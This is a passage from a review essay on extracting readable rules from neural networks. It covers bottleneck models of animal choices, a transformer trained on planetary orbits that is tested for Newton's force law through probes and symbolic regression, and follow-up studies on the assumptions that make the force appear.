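In the artificial tests, strong penalties left too few bottlenecks open and weak penalties left too many. Among the networks that predicted well, the simplest had the correct structure, and three random starts at each penalty strength were enough to find it.

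The choice is harder for real animals. The method matched the best hand-made model of 20 rats' choices, and did slightly better with a weaker penalty. For one rat, the strongest penalty left a single neuron that mixed seeking rewards with repeating earlier choices. A weaker penalty added a slower neuron for repetition, and a still weaker one added a third, very slow neuron that changed how the other two learned. The hand-made model also has a very slow component, but it acts directly on the choice. This difference could be a new finding about rats, but it comes from one network for one rat, and Miller and colleagues left a systematic comparison between animals to later work.

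Later studies have used the design for more complicated behaviour. Liu et al. (2024) applied it to monkeys in a competitive game, where a version of Q-learning with forgetting only partly explained the choices. *Disentangling Interpretable Cognitive Variables That Support Human Generalization* applies it to 41 people whose brains were scanned while they learned a task with several levels of hidden structure. The latent neurons matched the levels of the task. But the network had first trained on choices from a hand-made model, so some of this structure may come from that model rather than the people.

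### From a plot to a rule

Mutual information doesn't depend on the form of a relationship, so φ doesn't change it, but it also can't show what the form is. Its value would be the same whether faster recent growth made a halo's outskirts denser or thinner. Estimating a halo's growth from its profile requires another model, which Lucie-Smith and colleagues planned to build. The decoder gives the density for any radius and any values of the three neurons, but it is a trained network rather than a formula. Cranmer and colleagues, by contrast, found a formula for the density around haloes that people can evaluate by hand, with constants they can compare between datasets.

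A plot of ΔL shows the direction and size of every change, but it works only for one or two variables. For larger networks, Ji-An and colleagues fitted the change in each preference with a weighted sum of all current preferences. The weights are easy to read, but a linear fit misses curves like those in the monkeys' plots.

For a monkey's two-neuron network, they went from the plot to an equation. They connected each neuron to one option, so that its value could represent the value of that option. The plot suggested an unusual rule for unrewarded choices, and a symbolic search with PySR led to the same rule:

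Q_chosen ← Q_chosen + α₀(Q_other − Q_chosen),

with Q_other unchanged. The value of an unrewarded option drifts towards the value of the other option and not towards zero. If the chosen option has a value of 0.2, the other has 0.8 and α₀ is 0.5, the chosen option's value rises to 0.5 after a failure. Ordinary Q-learning with the same learning rate would lower it to 0.1. A model with the new rule predicted the monkey's choices better than models in which values fade towards zero, and almost as well as the network.

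The equation also shows that the choices do not fully determine the rule, because they depend only on the difference between the two values. If we replace each option's value by minus the other option's value, the difference stays the same on every trial, and so do all the predictions. But in this version, the chosen option keeps its value after a failure, and the unchosen option's value drifts towards that of the chosen one. A reward then acts mainly by lowering the value of the unchosen option. The first version is more natural, but the choices support only what both versions share, which is that a failure moves the monkey towards indifference.

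## Accurate orbit predictions without a readable force law

Most of the networks discussed so far had a narrow layer that researchers could read, and many also had structure chosen to suit the problem. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used a general-purpose network that had neither. They trained it on planetary orbits, then looked for Newton's law of gravity in its behaviour. Lemos and colleagues had recovered this law from orbits with a graph network, but they had built Newton's second and third laws into it.

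### Predicting the next position

The network was a transformer, the design behind most language models, with 109 million weights. Each of its 10 million training sequences described a simulated solar system with a star and up to ten planets, and listed their positions at intervals of a week or six months. The simulations included the star's gravitational pull on the planets but not the pull between planets. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 0.014 astronomical units wide (1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). The network predicted the next bin from the earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next word.

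It did this with an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the squared error from repeating the planet's last position when predicting one step ahead, and still about 1,000 times smaller at a hundred steps.

Accurate orbit predictions don't require a force law, since Kepler made his from the geometry of ellipses. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether their network had learned Newton's force law.

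### The inductive bias probe

When a few examples are compatible with many rules, a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to pick some of these rules over others. In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's future depends only on its state, which consists here of six numbers: the two masses, two coordinates of relative position and two of relative velocity. A network that has organised its knowledge around this state should extend any new function of the state sensibly from a few examples. The inductive bias probe tests this as follows:

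1. Choose a random weighted sum of the six state numbers and calculate it for 100 sequences.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these 100 examples, which means continuing its training on the new task.
3. Repeat with other weighted sums until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
4. Give all the copies the same new inputs and compare their predictions.

For two inputs x and x′, the comparison uses

I(x, x′) = −average of (mₖ(x) − mₖ(x′))²,

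where mₖ is the k-th copy and the average runs over all copies. The value is close to zero if the copies treat the two inputs alike, whichever function they have learned. Vafa and colleagues compared it with the value for an oracle, a small model that receives the true state. If two planets in different solar systems have the same state, for example, the oracle always gives them the same answer, and a network with a Newtonian inductive bias should do so too.

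The transformer did not. It often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

This probe tests what the network does with a new task, whereas an ordinary probe can pick up quantities that the network never uses. However, fine-tuning changes the network under test.

### Five formulas from one network

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformer to output the gravitational force. They first used the eight planets of our solar system and gave it the true force at 1% of the time steps. The forces it predicted at the other steps were inaccurate in both direction and size.

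They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems and ran a symbolic regression on its predictions. The program, PySR, received the planet's mass m₁, the star's mass m₂ and their distance r. It returned these formulas for five samples of the predictions, up to a constant factor:

| Sample | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂/r² |
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
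| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. The second is practically constant because the simulated planets had at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass. If m₁ is in solar masses, the formula always gives 0.5403.

The control was an oracle that looked up the two training examples with the most similar true states and averaged their forces. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples. The search and labels were therefore good enough to find the law when the predictions followed it.

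Vafa and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that the transformer extrapolates "as if it constructs different laws for each sample". According to their appendix, each sample consisted of 1,000 points drawn at random from the same test set, and one fine-tuned network made all the predictions. Random samples of one function should not follow different laws. More likely, no short formula fitted the predictions well, so the search returned a different bad one each time. The formulas show that the outputs didn't follow Newton's law, but they don't describe what the network computed instead. In terms of Wetzel's distinction between replicating a network's output and interpreting the network, these formulas probably didn't even replicate the output.

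The comparison with the oracle was also uneven, because the oracle received the masses and the transformer did not. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier star, so the positions alone are not enough to calculate the force. Vafa and colleagues partly compensated by including two labelled time steps from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data, but the transformer then had to remember a separate factor for each orbit.

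Two of their other results avoid this problem. For our solar system, they scaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1, which removes the masses, and the transformer still failed. They also trained a new transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses. Both bodies then move visibly, so their motion reveals both masses. The search returned m₁/eʳ, which grows with one of the masses and falls with distance but isn't Newton's law.

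### Whether fine-tuning erased the force

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the original transformer did represent the force and that fine-tuning destroyed this representation. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged. They fitted only a linear probe, which predicts the true force from a weighted sum of the values in one layer.

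On 50 test sets with unfamiliar conditions, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. The correlation was 0.05 after fine-tuning the whole network and 0.65 after fine-tuning only its last layer. A linear probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network had partly calculated the force. After fine-tuning, the neurons that had changed most were less correlated with speed and distance.

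Internò and colleagues blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the mass of the Sun. This could explain the bad force vectors for our solar system, but not the five formulas, because for those Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned on stars between half and five times the Sun's mass.

The probe also did not yield a readable law. Its average error was about 25%, and the best of seven candidates from a symbolic regression on its output was 0.1/r² plus a leftover term with sines. Another published candidate, 1/(1/r + 1.16), makes gravity stronger at larger distances. Internò and colleagues describe the inverse-square law as recovered, but someone who didn't already know the law would have had little reason to keep the 0.1/r² term and discard the one with sines.

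Their objection to fine-tuning is sound, though, and it applies to positive results as well as negative ones. In a simulated supernova, where the original network predicted badly, a linear probe for the energy had an error of 140%. Fine-tuning the whole network reduced the error to 18%, so a test based on fine-tuning would have mistaken what the network learned during the test for something it already knew.

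### Knowing enough for the next step

Vafa and colleagues' experiments with the board game Othello suggest why a network may predict well without having learned the underlying state. They trained several kinds of network on lists of moves, and nearly all the moves the networks predicted were legal. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions were often wrong but usually allowed the same next moves as the real board, because the networks had learned little about the board beyond what they needed to predict legal moves.

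Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, found a similar gap in networks that control simulated objects, such as a pole balanced on a cart. For one network trained on 30 control tasks, success at a task was unrelated to how accurately its internal model predicted what would happen next (rank correlation −0.11).

The transformer can predict an orbit without calculating a force, because its input sequence contains a long record of past positions and it only needs to continue the ellipse they trace.

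### Three assumptions that changed the result

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) tested which assumptions a transformer needs before the force appears in it. It used a simpler problem, with one planet, a fixed star of constant mass and 100 positions per orbit.

Their first assumption is that nearby positions should look similar to the network. With 7,000 bins per coordinate, each bin starts as an unrelated list of random numbers, so the network has to learn from the data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues examined the transformer that Vafa and colleagues had released and tried to read each bin's position from its list with a linear probe. The R² was only 0.86, and a circular orbit turned into four fuzzy clouds. In smaller experiments with sine waves, the error of this learned map followed

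1 − R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D is the amount of training data. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

This alone made longer forecasts worse. Each prediction became an input for the next, so small errors grew until the predicted planet fell into the star or flew away. The second assumption, stability, addresses this problem. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to handle imperfect inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, the network predicted better than the best version with bins, regardless of the amount of training data.

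The resulting network was still closer to Kepler than to Newton. The third assumption is that the future depends only on the immediate past. Liu and colleagues imposed it by limiting the network's memory to the last two positions. They then used linear probes to look for the force and for the parameters of the ellipse, and reported the best score from any layer:

| Positions in memory | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
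|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

Between these lengths the change was gradual, and each network contained a fair amount of the other description.

A short calculation shows why two positions favour the force. For a small time step Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + (Δt)² a(t),

where r is the position and a is the acceleration, which for a planet of fixed mass is proportional to the force. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it. With only two positions in memory, the acceleration is the one thing that the network can't get by simple addition and subtraction.

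The same equation makes the probe result less surprising. If a layer holds the two past positions and an accurate prediction of the next one, a weighted sum of the three gives the acceleration, even if the network never calculated it as a separate step. The high scores for the force's two components therefore partly result from good short-term prediction. The equally high score for the size of the force is stronger evidence, because the size is not a weighted sum of positions.

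The network with the long memory made more accurate forecasts, since a curve fitted to many positions is less sensitive to noise. Someone choosing between the two networks by accuracy would therefore have picked the Keplerian one, in which the force was harder to find.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their probes test only for quantities known in advance, and that the network doesn't output an equation. The star's mass was constant and the planet's mass didn't affect its orbit, so the network could not learn how the force depends on mass.

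### Adding physics to the training

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, again used bins and a long memory but added physical structure elsewhere. Their transformers took 32 moments of a two-body orbit as input and predicted the next 128. When the transformers were also trained to output the angular momentum, their squared position error, averaged over three training runs, fell from 1.08 to 0.14 AU². The runs without this extra task varied widely, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. As a check, Christou and colleagues replaced angular momentum with a quantity that is not conserved. The average error was then 2.02 AU², but angular momentum did better in only three of five paired runs.

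Another version contained a small module that processed the distances and relative motion of pairs of bodies and summed the results, much as a graph network sums messages. Its error was 0.06 AU², compared with 0.20 AU² for a transformer that used the same relative coordinates without the module.

The models still predicted forces poorly. After fine-tuning with 25 force labels per orbit, the average cosine of the angle between the predicted and true directions was 0.34 for the plain transformer and 0.54 for the best version. The true force points at the star, and a cosine of 0.54 corresponds to an error of 57°. The version that predicted forces best was not the best at forecasting ordinary orbits.

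### What a bottleneck would have added

None of these orbit experiments used a bottleneck, so they don't show whether one would have made the transformer readable. The closest work is *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics from high-dimensional observations*, which tests a pendulum rather than orbits.

A narrow layer alone might not have produced the force. To predict the orbit of a planet around a fixed star of known mass, as in the data of Liu and colleagues, a bottleneck needs four numbers. These could be Newton's (two for position and two for velocity) or Kepler's (the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse, and the planet's place on it). Each set can be calculated from the other, so either fits into the bottleneck and allows the same predictions. Neither set includes the force, which would appear only in the layers after the bottleneck, if at all.

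A bottleneck is more likely to encode the force if the rest of the network can use its output only as a force. Summing the messages in a graph network has this effect. For a single planet, one could fix the first two terms of the equation for r(t + Δt) above and let a two-neuron bottleneck compute a(t) from the current position. The network could then predict well only if the two neurons output the acceleration with hardly any distortion, and symbolic regression could look for how that acceleration depends on distance. But this design assumes Newton's second law, that forces determine accelerations, and leaves only the law of gravity to find.
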